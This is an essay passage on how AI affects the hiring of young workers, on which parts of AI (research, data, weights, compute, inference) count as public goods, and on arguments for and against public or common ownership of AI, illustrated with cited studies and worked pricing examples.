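The payroll evidence gives some support to that worry about juniors, though employers are mostly hiring fewer of them rather than firing more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The study follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and splits them into fifths by exposure.

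Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

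The economy as a whole shows no sign of mass displacement. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

The gap for young workers in exposed jobs came from hiring, since they weren't leaving or losing those jobs faster than others. Fewer workers of every age were leaving their jobs, and the decline among the young was at least as large in the most exposed occupations. Customer support is among the occupations where young employment fell, so the job in which AI helped novices most now also hires fewer of them. A company may need fewer newcomers if they become productive three times as fast, and it may need none if the assistant improves further.

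To separate AI use that replaces workers from use that extends them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyze the Economic Index's data on how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. They estimate how employment changed with automated use and with "complementary" use, which the index calls augmentation, holding the other kind and total use constant. In occupations with automated use one standard deviation higher (a measure of how far occupations typically lie from the average), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for older groups. One standard deviation more complementary use went with slightly higher employment for workers over 40, by 1.5 to 2.4 points, and no clear difference for the young.

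This is the best evidence so far that design matters for employment, but it is indirect. The index records only what Claude's users do, and many employers use other systems in other ways. It also doesn't capture new kinds of work, which Acemoglu and colleagues think matter most. Workers in the occupations with the lowest share of complementary use barely use Claude, though the result is similar when those occupations are excluded. With data from the latest editions of the index, automated use is still linked to lower employment among young workers, but the pattern for complementary use is mixed.

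One explanation for the age pattern is that young graduates mostly bring what schools and textbooks teach, and language models learned from much the same material. Experienced workers also know things that nobody wrote down. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on formal knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that depend on experience. The first pattern weakens once the economists account for the share of workers in an occupation who have a degree.

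Base pay hardly changed. Among people who stayed in their jobs, it grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations, and starting pay for young hires showed no clear relation to exposure. *The Turing Transformation* gives an example of a firm that keeps its skilled worker but cuts the pay. The firms in the payroll data seem instead to have maintained pay and hired fewer workers, perhaps because cutting wages is hard. However, the data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of the pay in the jobs where AI is most used.

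*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an asset manager's study, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but 6.7 percent weaker real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people used Claude heavily. For service workers the figure was 24.3 percent. It estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The two studies measure exposure differently and use different pay data, and neither rules out the other. A change in the mix of workers wouldn't easily explain the difference, because average pay should rise in an occupation that hires fewer juniors. AI mostly can't do service workers' physical tasks, so the large effect on their wage growth suggests that something else is affecting Edlich and Slok's figures.

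### Other explanations for the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, and critics have offered several other explanations for the drop in employment of young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the suspected cause. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment of young workers grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

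| Comparing occupations with similar | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, are mostly not exposed to AI, and adjusting for rate sensitivity changes the results very little. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates poorly explained the extra decline in entry-level hiring. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may miss how the latest increase affected office work.

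Remote work may make companies reluctant to hire beginners, who learn from sitting near colleagues. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires. The results seem to differ because the studies used different data.

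Adjusting for education changes the estimates most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the other. With all three adjustments, neither remaining gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. If a degree mostly signals the formal knowledge that AI has learned, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate is better. The smaller one is better if graduates suffered for a separate reason, for instance because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. However, young workers' employment also diverged by exposure in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, which worse schooling for graduates doesn't explain.

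The pandemic also makes the timing hard to interpret. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points or so of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was gone by November 2022. If the fall were only a reversal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years. That is good evidence of a lasting change, though remote work and disrupted schooling could also have lasting effects.

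The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, and might have been zero. In the payroll data it was 13.2 points. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A 2024 revision of the survey's population weights accounts for some of this. Young people whom ADP's customers didn't hire may also have found similar jobs at smaller firms. *Class of 2026*, from EPI, a think tank that focuses on workers' pay, finds job growth in the occupations that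 young graduates tend to fill.

Earlier versions of the study emphasized a 16 percent relative decline, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) calculated after removing whatever affected each firm as a whole. That method proved sensitive to how they prepare the data, and the current version relies on a simpler comparison that needs fewer assumptions but rules out fewer other causes. The economists call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. A fair reading is that young people's hiring has clearly weakened in exposed office jobs at large firms, that the shortfall across the economy is probably well below 19 percent, and that AI is a likely contributor of unknown size.

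In the American states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. But the heaviest users may also be states with many technology companies, which had hired too many people during the pandemic. The national pattern holds when the economists exclude those companies, but it would help to see the same test by state.

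### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* compares current white-collar employment with the level it would have reached had it kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published the report in November 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected under the earlier trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

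The shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the trend line. It is about 4.5 percent of the expected jobs after seven years, so a slowdown of two-thirds of a percentage point a year in underlying job growth, whatever the reason, would account for all of it. An aging workforce or slower immigration could cause that without AI. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it starts just after the pandemic hiring boom. The researchers name the end of that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes alongside AI.

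The same study also covers job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy overall. This fits the payroll data, which come from a different source. Postings are a loose measure of hiring, though, because AI has made them so easy to write that some employers may post jobs they don't really intend to fill.

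Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on economists' interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They also said that the most valuable uses often came from reorganizing roles around AI, as Engelbart expected of a new tool in 1962. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, however, and managers may be more willing to discuss jobs they left unfilled than people they laid off. A study of unemployment claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention, found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

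If AI mainly reduces hiring, contracts like the Hollywood writers' and the dockworkers' won't protect the people it affects. Someone who never gets a first job isn't covered by a contract and, in most of the United States, can't claim unemployment insurance.

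## Which parts of AI are public goods

Employers can use AI to replace workers or to assist them regardless of who owns it, so the question of who should own it has to be argued separately. Many people who want AI to be owned publicly or in common begin by calling it a public good. That term has a precise meaning in economics, and it fits only some parts of AI.

### Two properties

A public good is nonrival, meaning one person's use leaves no less of it for others, and nonexcludable, meaning nobody can practically keep people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates these properties with two neighbors, Bob and Sally. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally can't eat it, but both can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he can't stop Sally from benefiting. The definition doesn't depend on whether a government or a company supplies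 the good.

The economist Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for this definition, but his 1954 paper required only that one person's consumption take nothing away from anyone else's. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Richard Musgrave first joined the two properties in 1969. The two properties are worth separating for AI because they cause different problems. If a good is nonrival, it is wasteful to turn away someone who would benefit from it. If it is nonexcludable, sellers struggle to collect any money, because people can wait for others to pay.

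Suppose a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays for all of it, Bob gains 100 and she loses 50. Each would rather let the other pay, which economists call free riding, so the station may never go on air.

### How much to provide

Each person buys more of a private good, such as bread, until another loaf is worth only its price to them. A public good serves everyone at once, so Samuelson's condition is to keep providing it until the sum of what everyone would pay for one more unit equals the cost of that unit.

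Suppose a streetlight costs $100 a year and three households live on the street.

| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for a first light | $80 | $60 | $40 | $180 |
| Would pay for a second | $50 | $40 | $20 | $110 |
| Would pay for a third | $25 | $20 | $10 | $55 |

The street should have two lights, although no household would buy even one by itself.

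People's willingness to pay also depends on their income. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, gives an example with two people, Claude and Dorothy, in which Claude cares more about the public good. The right amount of the public good takes 60 percent of their total income if they have equal amounts to spend on themselves, two-thirds if Claude gets all the private spending, and half if Dorothy does. The right amount therefore often depends on how income is divided. The condition also counts a rich person's dollar the same as a poor person's, so it tests for waste but not fairness.

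### Similar terms

Several other terms sound like "public good" and mean something else.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Club good | Nonrival, at least until crowded, but excludable | A movie theater |
| Common-pool resource | Rival, but hard to keep people out of | Fish in the ocean |
| Global public good | A public good whose benefits cross borders | A stable climate |
| Commons, in Elinor Ostrom's sense | A resource that a community runs under its own rules | A shared irrigation system |
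| Public utility | An essential service that its provider must offer to everyone on regulated terms | Electricity |
| Publicly owned asset | Anything that belongs to a government | A post office |

"Commons", "utility" and "publicly owned asset" describe who runs something and how, while the other terms, including "public good", describe the thing itself. The Postal Service's address-reading machines are publicly owned, but they are rival and excludable, so they are not public goods. An old-fashioned radio broadcast was a public good even when a private company paid for it.

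"Common-pool resource" and "commons" are especially easy to confuse. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Ostrom, a political scientist, replied that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems where a defined group of users set limits, monitored one another, and punished violations mildly at first. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proposes running AI's data, computers, models and energy supply in this way. He argues that nonrival things need such rules too, since someone has to document and maintain them.

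A good can also move from one category to another. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital technology lets broadcasters shut out people who haven't paid. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights.

### A description or a demand

Someone who says that AI is a public good may be describing its economics or demanding that society treat it in a certain way. The United Nations mostly uses the term in the second sense. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance keeps a registry of software, data and other products that meet nine requirements. They include an open license, respect for privacy laws, a design that avoids harm, and relevance to the UN's development goals, none of which economists require of a public good.

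The registry held 241 products at the beginning of 2026. No AI system had won formal recognition when *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported on the registry in June. One reason is that developers often can't or won't say where their training data came from. Another is that most of the harm from AI occurs when people use a system, so a reviewer can't easily rule out harm at release.

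The Public AI Network's *Public AI* (2024) calls for funding to maintain public goods in AI permanently, along with public utilities for AI. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, rate projects on a six-level scale by how open they are, what purpose they serve, and who controls them. The lowest level is commercial software that a company shares freely, such as Meta's PyTorch. The highest is a system built with public data, models and computers; their example is Spain's Alia.

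These proposals concern what AI should become, so the fact that a chatbot requires a password doesn't count against them. But they need more justification than AI being nonrival, since movies are nonrival too and hardly anyone wants the government to take over the film industry. Musgrave's term "merit good" may be closer to what many advocates mean. He used it for things so important that a community shouldn't leave them to the market, even if they are rival and excludable, such as school lunches and housing for the poor. Calling AI a merit good requires a moral and political argument about how much people need it.

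### Sorting AI layer by layer

"AI" covers several things with different economic properties.

| Part of AI | Rival? | Excludable? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public good |
| Data | No | Yes, unless published | Club good |
| Secret weights | No | Yes | Club good |
| Released weights | No | Hardly | Public good |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Inference | Yes | Yes | Private good |
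| Published safety knowledge | No | No | Public good |

Published research is the clearest public good. Today's language models are built on the transformer, a design published in 2017, and one company's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. Hedoin points out in *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era* that journals can charge for their articles, which makes the articles a club good. But readers can pass on the ideas. A laboratory can keep new research secret for a while, at least until its engineers take what they know to other jobs.

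Data is nonrival too. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, compare it with machinery. If machines were nonrival, every autoworker could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time. Data already works this way, since any number of companies can train models on the same million labeled images. Yet it is often easier to keep others from using data than ideas, because a company can encrypt data and track who has access.

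In their simplest model, a company's output equals its data raised to a power, η, times its labor. If η is 0.05 and ten companies with equal amounts of equally useful data share it, each has ten times as much data and produces about 12 percent more with the same workers (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). But a company may refuse to share, because the data could help a competitor replace it. Software trained on images from hospitals across the country could recognize skin cancer much better than software trained on one hospital's images, but each hospital may gain too little from selling its images to do so.

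Jones and Tonetti compare three sets of rules for data. If companies own the data, they tend to neglect customers' privacy and share too little data with one another. If the government bans sharing, privacy improves, but the loss of useful data may outweigh that gain. If consumers own their data, they can weigh their privacy against the money from selling the data, and they can sell the same data to many buyers. The published version (2020) also concludes that consumer ownership can come close to the best possible result.

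That conclusion depends on consumers being unable to promise to sell their data to only one company. If they could, a company might pay them to keep their data from its competitors. The model also leaves out some harmful uses, such as insurers using medical data to turn away sick people. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the results depend on how the economists define data and rivalry. Two hospitals can both learn from the same scan, but a trading firm's data may lose most of its value once other traders have it. The gains from sharing may also be small in some cases. In a study of Amazon that Jones and Tonetti cite, sales forecasts improved as the company collected more weeks of data on a product, but hardly improved as it added more products to a category.

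Copying a model's weights doesn't use them up, so a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access has a club good. The exclusion is imperfect, because a competitor can train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers (distillation). A post on the blog Data Leverage Short Posts calls the leading laboratories' collective weights a "quasi-public good." Vincent, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, calls the laboratories' services "subsidized club goods" and warns that they only look like a public good. Vincent's term seems more accurate, because a company that offers cheap access can later raise the price or close an account.

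Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't practically recall the copies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* distinguishes these open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also disclose the training data and code. A license may still restrict what people can lawfully do with the weights, but the file itself is close to a pure public good. Because criminals can't be excluded either, a dangerous model may be a public harm.

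A person with a free copy of an AI model still needs computers to run it. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) describe released weights as "inert" without computers and engineers. They compare AI to a library whose books are free but so numerous that visitors have to hire a guide. Most open-source software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run.

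Compute is rival, because a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. Its owner can also easily meter it and deny access, so it is a private good even when a government owns it. A public supercomputer needs rules about who can use it. If everyone could use it without limit, it would become much like a common-pool resource, and users would compete for it by waiting in long queues.

Inference uses both nonrival weights and rival machines. A theater with empty seats can admit another viewer at no cost, but every answer from a model takes chip time and electricity. A chatbot subscription therefore pays for access to the weights and for a share of the machines. Tan and colleagues call such cases "impure public goods." If someone publishes an answer, it becomes nonrival, like the weights.

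Some benefits of AI research reach people who never use AI. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to keep a model under control and publishes it, every other laboratory can use it, and everyone is safer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect companies to spend too little on such work because they pay the full cost but get only a small part of the benefit.

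A country with enough at stake may pay for a safety project by itself. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 40, but none would pay for it alone. If one country hosts the leading laboratories and would gain 12, it has reason to fund the project even if the others pay nothing. It would still do too little safety work, because it has no reason to count the others' gains when deciding how much to do.

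Safety knowledge is also hard to separate from other knowledge about AI. Research that makes a model more reliable may make it more capable, so governments may want to keep it from their competitors. Producing safety knowledge takes chips, money and skilled researchers, which are all rival resources.

Tests that measure what models can do are harder to classify. Copying a test takes nothing from anyone, but once its answers end up in training data, a high score no longer means much. One developer's careless use can spoil the test for everybody, much as overfishing by one fleet can deplete a shared fishery. A group that guards access to a test may therefore serve the public better than one that publishes it.

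### Pricing a trained model

Secret weights are nonrival but excludable, so a company can charge for access and perhaps recover the cost of training. But a price high enough to do that keeps out some people who would gain from using the model.

Suppose people buy 100 − P uses of a model at a price of P per use. Each use costs 10 in compute, and training costs 2,000 however much people use the model. Before paying for training, the company earns (P − 10) × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of 55. Users gain (100 − P)² / 2, which is what the uses are worth to them minus what they pay.

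| | Price | Uses | Users' gain | Company's profit | Cost to taxpayers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist maximizes profit | 55 | 45 | 1,012.5 | 25 | 0 | 1,037.5 |
| The price just covers all costs | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Users pay for compute, taxes for training | 10 | 90 | 4,050 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,050 |

At the monopolist's price, people skip 45 uses that are each worth more than the 10 they cost. A break-even price helps only a little, because it must also cover training. Charging 10 produces by far the largest gain. In the chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* of *The Demand and Supply of Public Goods*, James Buchanan explains that once a pure public good exists, excluding anyone is inefficient because another user costs nothing. Here another user costs 10, so the right price is 10.

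But taxes may lead people to work or invest less. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the standard rule for public goods assumes taxes without such effects. If each tax dollar costs society k dollars once these effects are counted, paying for training from taxes gives a total gain of 4,050 − 2,000k. This is more than the 1,250 gain from break-even pricing as long as k is below 1.40. If a tax dollar costs society $1.30, for instance, the total gain is 1,450.

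Companies may also fail to train a model that is worth having. If training cost 2,100, no single price would cover it, because the most a company can earn above its running costs is 2,025. Yet the model would be worth 4,050 to its users. A company could cover the cost by charging eager users more, as AI companies do with subscription tiers. If it charged the full value of each use, it could sell all 90 uses without taxpayers' help, but it would keep the whole gain.

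### What the example leaves out

The value of the model in the example is already known, but someone has to decide whether to train the next one. A company has little reason to train it if it expects the government to offer something similar at cost. If the government decides instead, it loses the information that prices provide. Suppose people would buy only 70 − P uses of another model at a price of P. At a price of 10 they would buy 60, more than the 50 they buy of the first model at its break-even price, so the new model would look like a success. But its users would gain only 1,800, less than the 2,000 it cost to train. A private company would not have trained it, since it could earn at most 900 before paying for training.

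The example also assumes that there is always enough compute. Suppose instead that there are chips for only 60 uses of the first model. At a price of 10, people want 90 uses, so 30 go unmet. If access is random, the average use is worth 55, and the total gain falls to (55 − 10) × 60 − 2,000, or 700. That is worse than both the monopoly and the break-even price. Charging 40 is better, because people then want exactly 60 uses. The total gain is 1,600, and the price covers all but 200 of the training cost. When chips are scarce, free or very cheap access can waste them on people who gain little from the answer.

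Competition could bring the price down without any taxes. But if two companies each spend 2,000 on nearly identical models and compete until the price is 10, users gain 4,050 and the companies lose 4,000, for a net gain of only 50. Companies that foresee this will try to make their models different, which may give users better choices. In practice, customers don't always choose the cheapest model. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, describes research which found that closed models account for about 80 percent of use and cost six times as much as open ones on average. Open models performed about 90 percent as well at release and soon caught up. The researchers estimate that users could save about $25 billion a year by choosing models better. But some users may be paying for reliability or convenience, and a closed model may also cost more to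 run.

National borders complicate the tax-funded option. If half of the users live abroad, the country that pays 2,000 for training gets back only 2,025 of the 4,050. Its gain of 25 is smaller than any realistic cost of raising taxes, so it would lose money. Several countries could share the bill, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

The users' gain also leaves out losses to the workers a model replaces. The demand curve reflects what an employer saves by replacing someone, but not the pay that person loses by moving to a worse job. A low price makes it cheaper both to assist workers and to replace them, so a government doesn't favor either use just by selling access at cost.

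## The argument for common ownership, and the objections

In the pricing example, far more people could use a model once taxpayers covered the cost of training it. But a government could cover that cost without owning the model, by paying a company to train it and publish the weights. People who want the public to own AI therefore need other reasons, and they usually give several. They say that developers built AI out of everyone's knowledge, that charging for access wastes it, that a few companies are gaining too much power, and that those companies neglect uses that pay little. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and the claims call for different remedies.

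### Who built it

AI "was not created out of thin air," Senator Bernie Sanders said in June 2026, when he introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest American AI companies. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he traces AI to humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. In an op-ed, Sanders points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the training material similarly. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the public built AI and should own it. The claim also rests on research, since *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) notes that most notable AI models came from universities until the mid-2010s. Public grants pay for much university research.

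The same could be said of almost anything people make. Novelists learn to write from other novels, and drug companies depend on biology that taxpayers funded, yet hardly anyone wants the public to own half of every novel and drug. Some philosophers accept that the argument applies generally. Philippe van Parijs, whom Furendal quotes, regards taxes as a fee that producers owe for using what everyone inherited. That is a reason to tax all high incomes, whether or not they come from AI.

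Others think AI differs from a novelist who reads a few thousand books, because a developer copies nearly everything online and sells a product that may compete with the people who wrote it. Furendal treats this material as a "digital commons" that companies have enclosed, as landowners once fenced off shared pasture. A skeptic could answer that copying a website doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so a company can own its product while the material stays available to everyone.

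Furendal replies that the first companies got their data when it was uniquely cheap. Since then, AI-written text has flooded the internet and undercut the news sites that paid people to write, and models trained on other models' output may get worse. Models have kept improving since 2024, so a shortage of fresh human writing has hurt developers less than Furendal feared. The harm to people who write for a living is a better basis for a claim, but it supports compensating them rather than common ownership. Furendal concludes that the inheritance argument justifies sharing AI's benefits but doesn't by itself require changing who owns it.

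The argument also doesn't establish how large the public's share should be. Suppose a model is worth 100 and would be worth nothing if either the data or the company's computers and engineers were missing. Both sides can say that the whole 100 depends on them. An even split gives each 50, but if computers and engineers count as separate contributors, the data's share drops to a third.

It is also unclear who the heirs are. Sanders appeals to the knowledge of humanity, but his bill would pay dividends to Americans. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) is more consistent on this point, and it calls for control of the technology as well as a share of the profits. But no existing institution could hold AI on behalf of the whole world.

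### What rivalry wastes

A model's price keeps out people who would gain from using it, and competing companies each pay to train similar models. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) object to this duplication. They want the government to take over the two companies if investors give up on them. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centers something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Public laboratories could then cooperate and train fewer models.

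Some duplication is useful because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Suppose each laboratory spends 2,000 and has a 60 percent chance of a discovery worth 10,000. A second laboratory working independently raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 60 to 84 percent. The extra 24 points are worth 2,400, more than the second laboratory spends. A third adds only 9.6 points, worth 960, which is less than it spends. If the laboratories all hire from the same group of researchers and try much the same thing, even the second may add little.

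Competition also reduces the waste from excluding people. Schneier and Sanders describe leading models as close to interchangeable, with free ones only a few months behind. If so, someone who can't afford the best model loses only a few months of progress. But this weakens the case for buying the companies, since the public can already get something nearly as good for free. Schneier and Sanders answer that the two companies have exceptional staff and that many people would miss their products.

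The remedy for wasteful exclusion is to pay for models and release them. Furendal mentions public prizes. Voters or their representatives would choose the goals, the winning companies would recover their costs and could stay private, and anyone could use the results.

### Power in a few hands

Training Google's first transformer in 2017 cost about $900, and training its Gemini Ultra model in 2023 cost about $190 million, according to estimates Furendal cites. Large fixed costs favor large companies. In the pricing example, training cost 2,000 and each use cost 10, so a company with 500 uses would break even at a price of 14, while a newcomer with 50 uses would have to charge 50. The market may therefore end up with a handful of suppliers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a Democratic Countermodel to Private Dominance* finds that the few firms leading in models also control computing capacity,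 training data and cloud services.

Furendal considers two ways this could harm democracy. First, a small group of people decides how AI develops, and voters can only react. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it is also the right way to govern a business. His argument, like the inheritance argument, would apply to every large company. Second, rich companies gain power over government itself. They lobby for weaker rules, and struggling towns offer them tax breaks in return for jobs. Furendal thinks this is the most compelling reason for collective ownership, because compensating people leaves the companies' power intact, and companies that are powerful enough can also undermine regulation.

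A company strong enough to block a law, though, could probably also block its own nationalization (a government takeover). Perhaps that is why both *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* and Schneier and Sanders look to a financial crash as the moment to act. But a company that needs rescuing has lost much of the power that made public ownership seem necessary. If a company is still doing well, a government could first try breaking it up or requiring it to serve competitors, since either takes less political strength than nationalizing it.

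Another argument for public control is that AI is too dangerous to leave in private hands. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and governments do keep nuclear weapons to themselves. But the same danger also makes it alarming for a government to control AI with nobody able to refuse it.

### Uses that pay little

Companies build for customers who can pay. Suppose an AI tool saves its user an hour a week. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour would pay $100 a month for it. A home care aide earning $17 an hour wouldn't, because the time saved is worth about $74 a month at that wage, although the extra hour might matter more to the aide. A developer choosing between a tool for lawyers and one for aides will usually build the one for lawyers.

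Cooperatives have generally succeeded where members wanted much the same thing and no market supplied it. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, a study of Transkribus, software that reads old handwriting. Its customers, historians and archives, are few and have modest budgets, and the European Union spent €10.6 million on the two research projects that developed it.

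This claim is easy to believe, but it supports grants at least as well as ownership, because the funding built Transkribus. General models may also have narrowed the gap, since adapting one to a small group of users costs a developer much less than building a tool from nothing. The voice tool for Chinese couriers with impaired hearing came from a private delivery platform.

### Who would pay for the next model

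*The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* cites a Bloomberg estimate that private investors will put about $700 billion into AI in 2026. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research budget at $200 billion a year, so replacing all the private money would multiply the government's research spending several times over. The government would need to replace only part of it, because much of the money builds data centers to serve paying customers. Schneier and Sanders also expect some of it never to earn a return.

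A government that took over an existing model wouldn't have to pay for the computing used to train it, because the company already has. But investors would then expect to lose the next model too, and wouldn't pay for it. Paying the full market price would avoid this problem but would be very expensive. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion, though much of that comes from Alphabet's and Meta's advertising businesses.

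Waiting for a company to fail solves part of the problem, since its shareholders would have lost their money anyway. Schneier and Sanders would offer no golden parachutes to executives or investors. Without that condition, the prospect of a rescue would encourage investors to gamble. They would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone who disliked it leave. That is risky because the staff are most of what the government would be buying. One estimate that Furendal cites implies that salaries made up more than two-thirds of the cost of developing Gemini Ultra.

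Furendal thinks many engineers would accept less money for a chance to push the limits of knowledge, and cites the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and Operation Warp Speed as evidence that governments can pay for major technical projects. Each of these had one goal that officials could state in a sentence, whereas companies learn what people want from a general AI model partly by selling it to them. Operation Warp Speed, which sped up Covid vaccines, also relied on private companies, so it is a better precedent for public funding than for public ownership. Furendal also replies that voters might prefer slower progress and should be able to choose it.

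### Governments as owners

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against public ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute in June 2026. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI outright, from "soft" forms such as holding shares or agreeing to share profits. He rejects both because officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and the government would lose the information competing firms produce by trying different things. He also sees both as threats to speech and to freedom generally, and would instead deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

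The worry about speech is serious because people ask chatbots about politics. A government that owned the main chatbot could make it flatter the president and could read what people ask it. Schneier's *Build AI by the People, for the People* describes how China directs Alibaba, Huawei and other large companies to build products that support state surveillance. These companies are nominally private, so a government can get such products built without owning the companies. Private ownership protects people only where a company can refuse the government's demands and courts will uphold its refusal.

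Some on the left share these doubts. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) questions whether a large federal stake would do what socialists hope, because the very rich have so much political power and President Trump has floated federal stakes too. Its alternative is to put AI under purpose trusts, so that different bodies could pursue different public goals rather than profit. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans who once called Democrats socialists and now welcome government stakes in private companies.

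Thierer's objections are strongest if a public owner replaces the market. If a public model competes with private ones, people can use another model, and officials who made a bad choice would lose users. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes such a "public option." But private companies would still have to compete with a taxpayer-supported rival, which could drive out small firms before large ones.

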